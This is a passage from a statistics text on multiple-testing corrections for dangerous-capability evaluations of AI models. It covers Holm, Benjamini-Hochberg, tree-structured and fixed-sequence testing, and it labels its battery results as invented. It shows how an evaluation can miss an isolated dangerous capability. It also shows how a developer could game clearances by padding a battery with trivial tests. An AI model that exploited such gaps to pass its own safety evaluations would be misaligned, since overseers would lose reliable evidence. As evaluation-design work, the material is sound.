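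Sparse effects remain hard to find with many hypotheses and little data on each. In *Detecting Where Effects Occur by Testing Hypotheses in Order*, Bowers, Kim and Chen (2026) simulated a policy trial with 44 blocks of participants, where the policy had a moderate effect in nine blocks. Hommel's procedure detected at least one of the nine in only 8.5% of 10,000 simulations. They propose instead arranging the hypotheses in a tree and testing from the top down. In August 2026 they withdrew or reversed several of their claims for the tree method, but the errors they describe do not concern Hommel's procedure.

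### Corrections in small AI evaluations

The gains look less impressive in simulations on data that resemble AI evaluations. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested eleven ways of handling multiple comparisons while building evalstats, an open-source package for analysing evaluations. He generated pass/fail scores, continuous scores and five-point ratings for 3, 5, 10 or 20 models on a shared set of items, then compared every pair of models. He repeated each scenario 500 times. Some scenarios had no real differences between models, to measure false positives, and others had small to moderate differences.

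His measure of power is demanding. It is the share of repetitions in which the best model differs significantly from every other model. The table gives averages over sample sizes from 15 to 1,000 items:

| Correction | FWER, pass/fail | Power, pass/fail | FWER, continuous | Power, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 40.5% |
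| Hochberg | 2.3% | 22.0% | 3.2% | 40.6% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 3.1% | 41.6% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.0% | 41.5% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 4.9% | 41.6% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg (controls the FDR) | 2.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 45.5% |

Hommel's procedure was not among the eleven procedures compared. The closest to it was Hochberg's, which also uses the Simes test but is simpler and slightly less powerful. Hochberg's did almost exactly as well as Holm's. On real benchmark results, all pass/fail, Bonferroni had 12.0% power, Holm 13.4% and Shaffer 15.1%.

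Holm gains only about one percentage point here, compared with 20 or more in the two favourable columns for the invented battery, probably because so many of the nulls are true. Ten models make 45 pairs, and only nine involve the best model. If the other models are equal, Holm's divisor has fallen only from 45 to 37 by the last of those nine. Gains will be closer to Arawjo's in a battery where most nulls are true.

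Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure for samples of 30 items or more and Shaffer's for smaller ones. Romano–Wolf resamples the data to estimate how the comparisons are correlated, and corrects only as much as that correlation requires. It was unreliable with very few items, and its FWER on real data was 7.8% with ten. Arawjo also advises against it when any model has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome, which would be common for dangerous tasks that models seldom solve.

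Neither recommendation applies directly to a capability battery. Shaffer's procedure relies on logical constraints among pairwise comparisons. If models A and B differ, model C cannot equal both, so after one rejection at most one of the two remaining nulls can be true. The nine capabilities have no such constraints, because any combination of them may be above the threshold. Romano–Wolf benefits from scoring every model on the same items, but each capability in the battery has its own tasks. Holm and Hommel remain the natural choices for a developer comparing capabilities with a fixed threshold. The simulations also suggest that the choice between valid corrections often matters little. Using no correction, or no statistics, is the larger danger. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

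### A looser standard for exploratory batteries

Some batteries inform no immediate decision. A developer may screen dozens of capabilities early in training to decide where to look harder, and can tolerate a few false leads if most are real. Controlling the FDR suits this purpose, and the usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It has three steps:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
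2. Find the largest rank *k* at which the p-value is at most *k* × 0.05/*m*.
3. Reject the nulls at that rank and every rank above it in the list, even if some p-value along the way exceeded its own limit.

Here is an invented result for the nine alarm tests, with the limits for Holm's procedure alongside:

| Capability | Tasks solved | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
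| Vulnerability discovery | 21 | 0.0008 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 20 | 0.0020 | 0.0063 | 0.0111 |
| Exploit development | 18 | 0.0100 | 0.0071 | 0.0167 |
| Network intrusion | 17 | 0.0206 | 0.0083 | 0.0222 |
| Research engineering | 17 | 0.0206 | 0.0100 | 0.0278 |
| Acquisition planning | 12 | 0.30 | 0.0125 | 0.0333 |
| Resource acquisition | 11 | 0.42 | 0.0167 | 0.0389 |
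| Sequence design | 9 | 0.68 | 0.0250 | 0.0444 |
| Evasion of monitoring | 8 | 0.79 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Holm's and Hommel's procedures each report two capabilities, while Benjamini–Hochberg reports five. Benjamini–Hochberg uses the same limits as the Simes test of all nine capabilities together, and its guarantee holds under the same dependence condition.

The guarantee limits the average share of false alarms in the list as a whole. Research engineering, the last capability on the list, may still have more than a 5% chance of being a false alarm, because strong results for some capabilities loosen the cutoff for weaker ones. Suppose the model is far above the threshold on four capabilities and exactly at it on the other five. Benjamini–Hochberg will report at least one of those five about 10% of the time, twice the level that Holm's procedure allows. The FDR is still only about 2%, because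 a single false alarm is averaged with four correct reports. The guarantee also doesn't apply to part of the list. If the only biology capability among the five reports is a false alarm, a reader interested only in biology has no correct reports.

This makes the FDR a poor standard for clearances. Suppose the model solves four of 100 exploit tasks, which gives a clearance p-value of 0.024, and no other capability comes close to clearing. With nine tests, the limit for a single clearance is 0.0056, so the developer cannot clear exploit development. But they could add eleven tests of things the model obviously cannot do. Exploit development would then have the twelfth-smallest of twenty p-values, with a limit of 0.03, and would clear. Under Holm's procedure the extra tests would not help, because the limit after eleven rejections would be 0.05/9, which is still 0.0056.

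### Discovering behaviours with an FDR guarantee

The FDR is more useful when a search generates the hypotheses. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems at Google DeepMind in which one AI model proposes patterns in another model's behaviour and then checks them. Each pattern is a statistical claim, so a few striking examples cannot establish it. For example, a pattern might be that a model asked for pictures of cats in kitchens produces orange cats less than 40% of the time.

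They ran five tasks, two on text and three on images. The text tasks covered when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English and when it answers without hedging. The image tasks covered cats of particular colours, people's handedness and symmetrical patterns. To estimate the FDR without an answer key, they tried to replicate each reported pattern with 100 fresh queries. Five methods that relied on the searching model's own judgement had average FDRs of roughly 40% to 95%. The simplest method, asking the target model about its own behaviour, produced 7.5 reported patterns per run on the text tasks, of which about one replicated.

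Benjamini–Hochberg is a poor fit for such searches because the patterns may overlap in ways that break its dependence condition. Madras and colleagues used a variant called eBH, which works under any dependence. It replaces p-values with e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 when the null is true. An e-value is like the money a gambler holds after betting one dollar against the null at fair odds, so a large value is evidence that the null is false. For *K* hypotheses and a target FDR of α, eBH finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th largest e-value is at least *K*/(α*k*), then rejects the *k* nulls with the largest e-values.

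They split each method's query budget, using half to find candidate patterns and half to test them with new queries, and then applied eBH with a target of 10%. This brought the average FDR down to around the target but cut true discoveries by 36% on average. On the handedness task, however, the patterns found through self-report still had an estimated FDR of 29%, which may reflect badly specified hypotheses.

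Part of the lost power comes from having to fix *K* before the search begins. A developer who plans for 100 hypotheses but tests only 20 needs five times as much evidence for each as one who planned for 20. The paper's new method, DISCO, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. To keep the guarantee, the standard version hides the target's outputs from the model that chooses what to test next, and shows that model only a coarse category for the evidence so far. DISCO's standard version also stops testing a hypothesis once the evidence is very strong or after a set number of rounds. The guarantee then holds with a probability of about 97% on average.

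With the same query budget and 10% FDR target, DISCO found about 7.1 replicable patterns per run on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks, while a similar method that fixed *K* in advance found 4.4 and 4.1. DISCO's estimated FDR averaged 1% or less. A baseline that tested each hypothesis separately, with no correction for their number, did about as well on both measures in these experiments, but it failed to control the FDR in synthetic tests where real patterns were scarce. A search for rare dangerous behaviours would probably resemble those synthetic tests more closely.

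The behaviours in the study were harmless, and Madras and colleagues caution that a pattern may not hold beyond the kind of prompts that revealed it. The results therefore support using the method to generate leads, but provide little evidence of how well it would detect dangerous capabilities. Bowers and colleagues similarly consider the FDR suitable for findings that a follow-up study will check, and the FWER for findings that lead directly to action. A developer who follows up a lead should use new tasks for the confirmatory test, because some of the capabilities that looked worst in the screen will have done so by chance.

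## Testing from the whole battery down to single capabilities

Holm's and Hommel's procedures start with the nine capabilities and correct for their number. A developer can instead start with the whole battery, testing first whether the model is above the threshold on any capability, then in which domains, and only then on which capabilities. Bowers and colleagues proposed this tree method for policy trials, with the whole trial at the top and colleges, yearly cohorts and blocks of students below. They did not apply it to AI models, so using it on a capability battery extends their work. Their basic guarantee, for the case where every null is true, still holds after the corrections of August 2026.

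### Thirteen hypotheses in a tree

The invented battery already has the right shape. The root of the tree is the whole battery, with three domains below it and three capabilities below each domain, which makes 13 nodes. Each has its own null hypothesis for the alarm test:

| Node | Null: the model is at or below 10% on | Attempts | Solved tasks needed to reject at 0.05 | False-alarm rate if every true rate is 10% |
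|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole battery | all nine capabilities | 900 | 106 | 4.5% |
| Domain | all three of its capabilities | 300 | 40 | 3.8% |
| Capability | that capability | 100 | 16 | 4.0% |

The method requires that a group's null be true exactly when all the nulls beneath it are true. So if the model is above the threshold on exploit development, the nulls for cyber and for the whole battery are also false.

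Whether the condition holds depends on how the developer words the group nulls. If the cyber null were that the model solves at most 10% of cyber tasks on average, a model with true rates of 20%, 4% and 3% would satisfy it while exceeding the threshold on one capability. The null has to be that the model's true rate is at most 10% on each of the three capabilities. The developer can still use the pooled count as the test, because a model that satisfies this stricter null rarely reaches the cut-off. But a pooled count can hide a strong result on a single capability. A model that solves 60% of exploit tasks and 2% of all others will solve about 76 of the 900, and the root test will almost never reject. A Simes test of the nine p-values would reject for this model, because 19 solved tasks on one capability are enough.

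The tree suits alarms better than clearances. In a clearance tree, the root null would be that the model is at or above 10% on every capability, and rejecting it would show only that the model is below the threshold on at least one. A release decision still requires the model to pass all nine clearance tests. If it fails, the developer can then use the tree to locate the problem.

### The procedure and one run of it

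The tree stopping rule says that the developer tests a group or capability only after rejecting every group above it. For the battery, this gives three steps:

1. Test the root at 0.05. If the test does not reject, stop.
2. If it rejects, test each of the three domains at 0.05.
3. In each domain where the test rejects, test the three capabilities at 0.05. Leave the capabilities in the other domains untested.

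Suppose the model solves 119 of the 900 tasks, spread as follows:

| Domain | Solved on each capability | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12, 9, 10 | 31 | no rejection; capabilities untested |
| Cyber | 22, 18, 13 | 53 | rejection; the first two capabilities also reject |
| Autonomy | 17, 10, 8 | 35 | no rejection; capabilities untested |

The developer runs seven of the 13 possible tests and reports vulnerability discovery and exploit development. With Holm's or Hommel's procedure, the developer would report only vulnerability discovery, but both procedures give a stronger guarantee than the tree does when every test is run at the 0.05 level.

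The model solved 17 tasks in research engineering, the first autonomy capability. That would be enough for an alarm if the developer tested the capability alone, but the autonomy total was too low for the procedure to test that branch's capabilities individually. **A branch has not been shown safe just because it was left untested or its own test failed to reject.** None of the six capabilities in biology and autonomy comes near the clearance cut-off of four solved tasks, so a system card should list them as "not tested individually", not as below the threshold. The root test already needs all 900 attempts, so the tree reduces the number of tests but not the number of attempts, and the developer can still publish the results for the untested capabilities.

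### Weak control takes one line to prove

If all 13 nulls are true, every rejection is a false alarm. The stopping rule lets the developer reject something lower down only after rejecting the root, so

P(any false rejection) = P(the root test rejects) ≤ 0.05

For weak control, only the root test has to be valid. Random assignment guarantees this in a randomised trial, but in the battery it depends on the assumption that the attempts are independent. The lower tests can share data with the root or depend on each other in any way. The procedure would still have weak control even if they used a level of 0.5, which shows how limited a guarantee weak control is.

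Bowers and colleagues illustrated the result with simulations on trees with two to 100 branches at each node and up to 262,144 end nodes. They ran 10,000 simulations for each tree, each starting with a random p-value between 0 and 1 for the root. If it was 0.05 or lower, they drew independent p-values for the next layer, and they continued down wherever a p-value was low enough. For each number of branches, the highest FWER was between 4.8% and 5.5%, which is within simulation error of 5%.

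The agreement is expected because the proof shows that the FWER equals the root's own false-positive rate. The paper's count of tests looks wrong, however. It gives an average of at most about 2.5 tests per run, but with 100 branches, a 5% chance of opening the second layer alone adds an average of five tests. This does not affect the FWER, which does not depend on the number of tests.

### Boundary nulls and the failure of strong control

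Consider again the model that solves 60% of exploit tasks and exactly 10% of everything else. The root and cyber tests nearly always reject, and rightly so. The developer then tests biology, autonomy, vulnerability discovery and network intrusion, whose nulls are all true. If each test has exactly a 5% false-positive rate and they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

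With the whole-number cut-offs in the table of nodes, the chance of at least one false positive is about 15%. That is lower than the 34% from running eight uncorrected capability tests after a single pooled test, but still far above 5%.

A tree with only two layers can have the same problem. If the root's null is always rejected and four of its five children have true nulls, the FWER is again 1 − 0.95⁴. In one simulation by Bowers and colleagues, the root had four branches and all the real effects were in one of them. The uncorrected procedure made at least one false rejection in 14.7% of runs, close to the 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% expected with three true nulls.

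The exploit example has ten true nulls, but the calculation used only the four boundary nulls, which are true nulls whose parent in the tree is false. The procedure can wrongly reject a boundary null after correctly rejecting its parent. The other six true nulls are the capabilities in biology and autonomy, and they don't need to be counted separately.

To see why, suppose the developer rejects a true null. If its parent is false, it is a boundary null. If its parent is also true, the stopping rule requires the developer to have rejected the parent first. The same reasoning applies to the parent, and so on up the tree until we reach either a boundary null or a true root null. If the root null is true, every null is true and weak control applies. If the root null is false, the developer makes a false rejection exactly when they reject at least one boundary null. The argument uses no assumption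 about independence or power.

The number of boundary nulls depends on where the dangerous capabilities are. The percentages below assume that tests of false group nulls always reject, and that the tests of boundary nulls are independent with exact 5% rates:

| Capabilities above the threshold | Boundary nulls | FWER |
|---|---|---|
| All three in one domain | the other two domains | 10% |
| One | two domains and two capabilities | 19% |
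| One in each of two domains | one domain and four capabilities | 23% |
| One in each of three domains | six capabilities | 26% |
| All nine | none | 0% |

The uncorrected tree therefore does worst when dangerous capabilities are scattered across domains, which creates more chances for a false positive than when they fill one domain.

The FWER also depends on which claims count as errors. In the simulated trial with 44 blocks, where nine blocks in one college had real effects, the uncorrected tree procedure wrongly rejected at least one individual block in 3.8% of runs. Counting false rejections of colleges and cohorts as well raised the figure to 7.7%. A developer who applies safeguards to a whole domain after an alarm at that level should use the wider count.

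### The joint hypotheses that the tree leaves out

Closed testing avoids this inflation because the developer can report a capability only after rejecting all 256 joint hypotheses that contain it. The tree tests at most three of them: the whole battery, the domain and the capability itself.

The group that matters for the error rate is the group of all the true nulls, which in the exploit example means the eight capabilities other than exploit development. It includes all of biology, all of autonomy and two-thirds of cyber, so it is not a node in the tree. The tree covers it in four separate pieces, the four boundary nulls, each with its own 5% chance of error. When every null is true, the group is the root, and a single test at 0.05 covers it.

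Adding a few of the missing hypotheses helps a little. The developer could report a domain only after rejecting the joint hypotheses for each pair of domains, and do the same for pairs of capabilities within a domain. In the exploit example, the true nulls would then fall into two groups, biology with autonomy and vulnerability discovery with network intrusion, and the FWER would be at most 10%. To lower it to 5%, the developer must either test more groups that cross domains or use stricter levels. *Group Inference in High Dimensions with Applications to Hierarchical Testing* (2019) describes a 2008 method by Meinshausen that uses stricter levels. It keeps the stopping rule and applies a Bonferroni correction within each layer, so the battery's domains would be tested at 0.05/3 and its capabilities at 0.05/9.

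### A single chain needs no correction

The problem arises when several branches are open at once. If the hypotheses form a single chain, in an order the developer fixes before seeing the results, every test can use the full 0.05 level. The developer tests the first null hypothesis, moves to the second only after rejecting the first, and stops permanently at the first test that fails to reject.

Grandhi, Guo and Romano (2015), in *Control of Directional Errors in Fixed Sequence Multiple Testing*, give a short proof. All the nulls before the first true null in the chain are false, so rejecting them is not an error. The developer cannot reach the nulls after it without rejecting it. A false rejection therefore occurs exactly when that first true null is rejected, which happens at most 5% of the time. The proof holds however the tests depend on each other. Drug trials often use such chains,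 for example by testing a drug's secondary outcomes only after it has succeeded on the primary one.

Each path down the tree is also a chain. A developer who decided in advance to run only three tests, first on the whole battery, then on cyber, then on exploit development, would need no correction, even though the tests share attempts.

Rosenbaum (2008), in *Testing hypotheses in order*, showed that the idea extends beyond single chains to successive groups of hypotheses. His condition, as restated by Bartroff and Song (2013) in *A Rejection Principle for Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses*, is that whenever all the earlier nulls are false, at most one null in the next group can be true. The developer moves to the next group only after rejecting every null so far.

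Rosenbaum's example is a study of chromosome damage in 36 tuberculosis patients, before and after drug treatment, and in 36 healthy controls. The first null is that damage after treatment is no higher than the midpoint between the patients' level before treatment and the controls' level. If that is false, damage after treatment must be higher than at least one of those two levels. At most one of the next two nulls, "no higher than before" and "no higher than in the controls", can then be true, so each can be tested at 0.05.

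The three domains fail this condition. Rejecting the root rules out all three domain nulls being true, but two of them still could be. With only two domains, at most one null could be true, and the domain tests would need no correction. The capability tests would still need one, because several of their nulls could be true at once. Bartroff and Song also show that closed testing always meets the condition when the developer works from the largest joint hypotheses to the smallest. If two joint hypotheses of the same size are both true, the larger one that combines them is also true, and the developer must have rejected it before testing either one.

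A chain's guarantee covers only one kind of claim. A developer might want to make two kinds, reporting an alarm if the rate is significantly above 10% and a clearance if it is significantly below, and continuing to the next step in either case. The developer could then make a claim in the wrong direction, raising an alarm when the true rate is below 10% or giving a clearance when it is above. Grandhi and colleagues found that, if the tests may depend on each other in any way, controlling this error as well requires halving the significance level at each step, from 0.05 to 0.025 to 0.0125 and so on. If the tests are independent and their statistics come from one of several common families of distributions, including the normal, every step can use 0.05.

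### Severity ladders and uneven abilities

A chain seems well suited to dangerous capabilities that can be ranked from mild to severe. In cybersecurity, a developer could test vulnerability discovery first, then exploit development and then network intrusion, each at the 0.05 level, and report the most severe capability reached.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* builds its model on such a ranking. It places all tests on a single scale of severity and assumes that an AI system always fails tests above its true level. In this model, tests can miss dangers but never raise false alarms, so the highest level detected is a lower bound on the true level. The paper notes that evaluators and safety researchers expect more severe capabilities to be harder for AI systems, which it calls tentative support for the ranking.

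A chain's error guarantee does not need this assumption. The proof uses only the first true null, wherever it falls, so any order is valid if the developer fixes it in advance. The ranking matters for finding dangers, because when a model's abilities are uneven, the developer may have to stop at a low rung even though the model is dangerous at a higher one.

Suppose the model's true rate is 10% on vulnerability discovery and 60% on exploit development. The first test stops the chain 96% of the time, before the developer tests exploit development. A test of exploit development alone would raise an alarm almost every time. The chain still keeps the false-alarm rate below 5%, but it nearly always misses a capability at six times the threshold.

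A ladder is most plausible when the milder skill is a necessary step in the more severe one. An attacker who breaks into a network usually has to find a weakness and exploit it. But a model with access to a scanner or a published exploit could skip the earlier steps, so its success on intrusion tasks would be weak evidence that it can find vulnerabilities. The difficulty of the tasks also has to follow the ranking. If the vulnerability tasks are harder than the exploit tasks, the ladder is wrong for that battery, even if it ranks the skills themselves correctly. Skills in different domains seem to have no natural order, since sequence design doesn't require a model to be good at evading monitoring.

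Pesticide studies have a firmer basis for their ranking. Bartroff and Song describe a search for the highest dose that does not harm other species, where the null hypothesis at each dose is that it is unsafe. They assume that a higher dose is never safer than a lower one, which is usually reasonable for a single chemical. A developer would need comparable evidence about capabilities, such as results showing that many earlier models almost never succeeded on a higher rung without also succeeding on the rungs below.

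Without such evidence, a separate ladder for each domain is safer, because one weak result then cannot stop testing across the rest of the battery. With three ladders, the level for each must be corrected to 0.05/3, which raises the cut-off on every rung from 16 solved tasks to 18.

Even when the ranking is right, stopping does not show that the model lacks the more severe capabilities. A model with a true rate of 15% on the first rung fails to trigger that alarm 57% of the time at the ordinary cut-off, and the developer then leaves the higher rungs untested. To clear those rungs, the developer needs clearance tests. These start with the most severe capability, which the model is most likely to lack, and work down the ladder until a test fails to clear a capability.

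## How power falls on the way down the tree

The root test uses all 900 attempts, a domain test uses 300 and a capability test uses 100. Smaller tests can miss improvements that larger ones detect, so a model can trigger the alarm for the whole battery without triggering any alarm below it. When the improvement is confined to one capability, that capability's test can detect it even if the root test does not.

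### The square-root rule

Suppose the model's true success rate is 13% on all nine capabilities, and the threshold is 10%. Over *n* tasks, it will solve about 0.03*n* more than a model at the threshold. The number solved by a model at the threshold has a standard deviation of √(*n* × 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3√*n*. Dividing the excess by this standard deviation gives a signal of 0.1√*n*, so pooling nine times as many tasks triples the signal.

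A one-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects when the observed excess is at least 1.645 standard deviations. If the count is roughly normally distributed, and varies as much at 13% as at 10%, then

power ≈ Φ(0.1√*n* − 1.645)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The last column of the table uses the battery's actual whole-number cut-offs instead of this approximation:

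| Test | Attempts | Signal | Power, normal approximation | Power, exact cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole battery | 900 | 3.0 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| One domain | 300 | 1.7 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| One capability | 100 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The developer will usually learn that the model is above the threshold in at least one domain, but has only about an even chance of confirming this for any particular one.

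Bowers and colleagues give the general version for a trial with *N* participants and *k* branches at each node. A node at level *ℓ* has *N*/*k*^(*ℓ*−1) participants, so each step down divides the signal by √*k*. Their tests are two-sided, so they can also reject when the treatment does harm, but the original formula left out that case. With no effect, it gave a rejection rate of 2.5% instead of the correct 5%. The August 2026 correction restores the missing term, which is negligible when the signal is strong but adds up over many nodes where it is weak. The alarm test is one-sided, so its formula has no second term.

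A developer can use the same formula before testing to decide how many tasks to write. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 13% on a single capability, the developer would need about 620 tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates how many questions are needed to detect a three-point difference between two models with 80% power. Comparing two models on shared questions requires a different formula from comparing one model with a fixed threshold, but in both cases halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

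### The chance of reaching a node

Path power is the probability that every test above a given node rejects, so that the developer reaches the node. For a domain, it is the power of the root test, 0.91 in this example. For a capability, it is the probability that the root and domain tests both reject. If all the tests rejected independently, multiplying 0.91 by 0.53 would give a path power of 0.49, and multiplying again by 0.26 would put the chance of reporting the capability at 0.13.

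That calculation treats the three tests as independent, but they share tasks. A domain's 300 attempts are a third of the battery's 900, and a capability's 100 are a third of its domain's. The correlation between a parent's result and its child's is roughly the square root of the shared fraction, or 0.58 for both steps. If the root test has rejected, the model probably did better than expected on cyber tasks too, which makes the cyber test more likely to reject. Allowing for this correlation in the normal approximation gives noticeably different results:

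| Event, with all nine capabilities at 13% | Multiplying the separate powers | Allowing for shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reaches a given capability | 49% | 52% |
| Developer reports that capability | 13% | 21% |

Bowers and colleagues define path power as the product of each test's chance of rejecting, given that all the tests above it have rejected. This product is exact, but the result is approximate when the developer fills it in with figures from the power formula, which doesn't account for the results of the higher tests. The error is small when the higher tests nearly always reject, because knowing that they rejected then adds little information.

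Simulation avoids the problem. The developer can draw nine counts at the assumed success rates, run the whole tree on them and repeat this several thousand times. The Python library described in *evalci* (2026) already offers something similar. It calculates power with a normal approximation, but can switch to simulation when two models tend to find the same items hard. The library was partly a response to earlier research showing that standard language test sets are too small to detect many of the differences that papers report.

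### One strong capability among nine

Now suppose the model's true rate is 20% on exploit development and 10% on everything else. It will solve about ten extra tasks. That is a signal of 3.3 standard deviations among the 100 exploit tasks, where the standard deviation is 3, but only 1.1 among all 900 tasks, where it is 9. Pooling nine capabilities triples a signal they all share, but reduces a signal in only one of them by two-thirds.

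The table compares the tree with a flat Bonferroni correction, which tests all nine capabilities directly at 0.05/9. All figures use the normal approximation, and those for the tree allow for shared tasks:

| Probability that | All nine at 13% | Exploit development at 20%, the rest at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The root test rejects | 91% | 30% |
| The tree reports exploit development | 21% | 25% |
| Flat Bonferroni reports exploit development | 6% | 79% |

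In the isolated case, the exploit test would reject about 95% of the time if the developer ran it alone. But the tree cannot report exploit development more often than the root test rejects, so it does so at most 30% of the time, however good the lower tests are. These figures are sensitive to the assumed rate. At 20.5% instead of 20%, the root test rejects 32% of the time and the flat test 83%. The approximation also overstates the flat test's power. With the exact cut-offs and a true rate of 20%, the root test rejects 28% of the time and the flat test 64%, which is still a large gap.

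If only one capability is above the threshold, its success rate would have to be about a third for the root test to reject 80% of the time. That assumes the other eight are at the threshold. If they are below it, their shortfall cancels part of the excess, and the one capability would need a higher rate.

The tree does better when the improvement is widespread. With all nine capabilities at 13%, the flat correction reports at least one of them only 44% of the time, while the root test detects an improvement 91% of the time. Bowers and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of a binary tree with 256 blocks, half of them affected. With ten participants per block and a small effect, neither the tree nor Hommel's procedure regularly found individual affected blocks, but the tree correctly rejected about five group nulls per run. With 100 participants per block and a larger effect,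 the tree found an average of 19.6 affected blocks and Hommel's procedure found 5.2. The simulation drew the parent and child p-values independently, so it left out the effect of shared data.

Pooling starts to help when about three of the nine capabilities rise together, because the pooled signal then equals the signal from each raised capability alone and the root test doesn't have to divide its level by nine. In general, this threshold is the square root of the number of capabilities. *Asymptotic Independence of the Sum and Maximum of Dependent Random Variables* (2022) finds a similar boundary for very large numbers of tests. When the number of real signals is far below the square root of the number of tests, a test based on the sum may reject hardly more often than its false-positive rate. A test based on the single largest result has the same weakness when many signals are real but each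 is faint.

A new general-purpose model that has improved in every area probably resembles the widespread case, while a model fine-tuned on exploit code would be closer to the isolated one.

Path power also affects false alarms, because the developer can wrongly reject a boundary null only after reaching it. Bowers and colleagues stress this unusual link between power and error. The stronger the root test, the more often the developer reaches branches where false alarms can happen. But a weak root test protects less than multiplication suggests. In the isolated case, multiplying the root's 30% by the biology test's 5% gives a 1.5% chance of a false biology alarm. The normal approximation with shared tasks gives 3.9%, because a lucky run on biology tasks also helps the root test reject.

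### A root test for both cases

The developer could replace the pooled count with the Bonferroni joint test, which uses only the strongest capability's result. This test is much better at finding an isolated capability but much worse at detecting a widespread rise.

As *Adaptive L-statistics for high dimensional test problem* (2024) points out, analysts seldom know in advance whether to expect a few strong signals or many weak ones. The developer can therefore run both tests at 0.025 and reject the root null if either rejects:

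| Root test | All nine at 13% | One at 20%, the rest at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled count at 0.05 | 91% | 30% |
| Strongest capability at 0.05 | 44% | 80% |
| Both, each at 0.025 | at least 85% | at least 72% |

The combined test has at least as much power as its better component run at half the level. *Spatial-Sign based Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* (2024) uses this bound for a similar pair of tests. Combining therefore loses at most about six percentage points of power in the widespread case and eight in the isolated one. That seems a small loss in exchange for raising the chance of detecting an isolated danger from 30% to more than 70%.

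More elaborate tests may add little. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) compared six tests, including higher criticism, which looks for an unusual number of small p-values. When higher criticism beat the test based on the strongest result, the signals were usually common enough for a sum-based test to do even better.

Statisticians often combine such pairs with the method proposed in *Cauchy combination test* (2018). It converts each p-value *p* to cot(π*p*), averages the results and, for a test at 0.05, rejects if the average exceeds 6.3. *Spatial-Sign based Maxsum Test for High Dimensional Location Parameters* cites a result that this has more power than relying on the smaller p-value. The method suits the battery less well, because a p-value near 1 becomes a large negative number that can cancel the evidence from a small p-value. *Nonparametric Change-Point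 Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions* (2026) adds a condition to its power result to rule out this kind of cancellation.

Suppose the model solves 20 exploit tasks and only 56 of the other 800. The strongest-capability test gives a p-value of 0.018 after multiplying by nine, and the pooled test gives 0.95. The Cauchy method converts these to about 17.9 and −6.2, which average 5.8, too low to reject. Running the two tests at 0.025 each does reject. This simpler rule is the safer choice here, because the strongest-capability test should catch a model that is good at one dangerous task and poor at everything else.

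Bowers and colleagues faced another form of cancellation, in which a policy may help in some places and harm in others, leaving little average difference between the treated and control groups. Their proposed root test compares the two groups on six scores for each participant, including the raw outcome, its rank and its average distance from the other outcomes. The test is of little use for the battery because there is no control group, and because ranks and distances add no information when every result is a pass or a fail.

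Changing only the root test is not enough, because the pooled cyber test has a power of about 61% in the isolated case and would then limit the tree's power. The developer should use the same pair of tests for each domain as at the root. An exploit result strong enough to trigger the strongest-capability test at the root will then also trigger the cyber test and the exploit test, because their cut-offs are looser. The tree would therefore report exploit development at least 71% of the time.

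### Grouping capabilities that rise together

A developer can also choose the groups to suit the pooled test. Suppose three capabilities have a true rate of 16% and the other six are at 10%. The root test rejects about 64% of the time however the three are grouped. If they share a domain, that domain's test has 97% power, compared with only 31% for each domain's test if they are all in different domains. Putting them in one domain also leaves fewer boundary nulls.

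The developer would need evidence from earlier models to justify grouping. If sequence design and research engineering have usually improved together, perhaps because both depend on programming, the developer could put them in one group. An alarm for that group would be harder to act on, however, because it would not show whether the model needs biology safeguards or autonomy safeguards. Grouping also does not help detect a capability that improves alone.

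The developer has to choose the groups before seeing the new model's results. Otherwise they could group the three highest scores, and chance alone would often make that group look dangerous. Bowers and colleagues take their groups from the administrative structure of each trial. They have also tried forming groups from the data, such as by clustering blocks with similar participants, but report only preliminary simulations.

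### Testing a critical capability outside the tree

If a capability would be especially dangerous to miss, the developer can skip the higher tests. They might remove exploit development from the tree, test it directly at the 0.01 level and leave 0.04 for the other eight capabilities. At a true rate of 20%, the direct test has about an 84% chance of detecting the capability, compared with 25% using the original tree.

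This reduces power for the rest of the battery. The root test now has 800 attempts and a stricter level, so its power against a rise to 13% falls from 91% to 86%. Removing three critical capabilities and testing each at 0.01 would leave the root test with 600 attempts and a level of 0.02, and its power would fall to 65%. A developer can treat one or two capabilities this way without losing too much power, but not every capability that worries them.

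A developer can sometimes recover part of the lost power. *Interpretable and Validatable Uplift Modeling* (2026) describes the fallback procedure, which tests hypotheses in a fixed order and carries the level of each rejected null forward to the next test. If the direct test rejects, the developer can run the rest of the tree at the full 0.05. If it does not, the 0.01 is lost. This procedure keeps the overall FWER at 0.05 only if the tree has strong control at whatever level it receives, which the uncorrected tree lacks.

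### The simulated Detroit Promise trial

Bowers and colleagues modelled their 44-block simulation on a trial of support for community college students in Detroit. With five colleges and three yearly cohorts in each, the blocks form a tree of 65 nodes. Each block had 50 students, and the effect in each of the nine affected blocks was 0.3 standard deviations.

| Result | Uncorrected tree | Hommel's procedure |
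|---|---|---|
| Found at least one affected block | 34.0% | 8.5% |
| Found at least two | 24.9% | 0.3% |
| Average number found, when any were | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| FWER over individual blocks | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| FWER over all nodes | 7.7% | tests only blocks |

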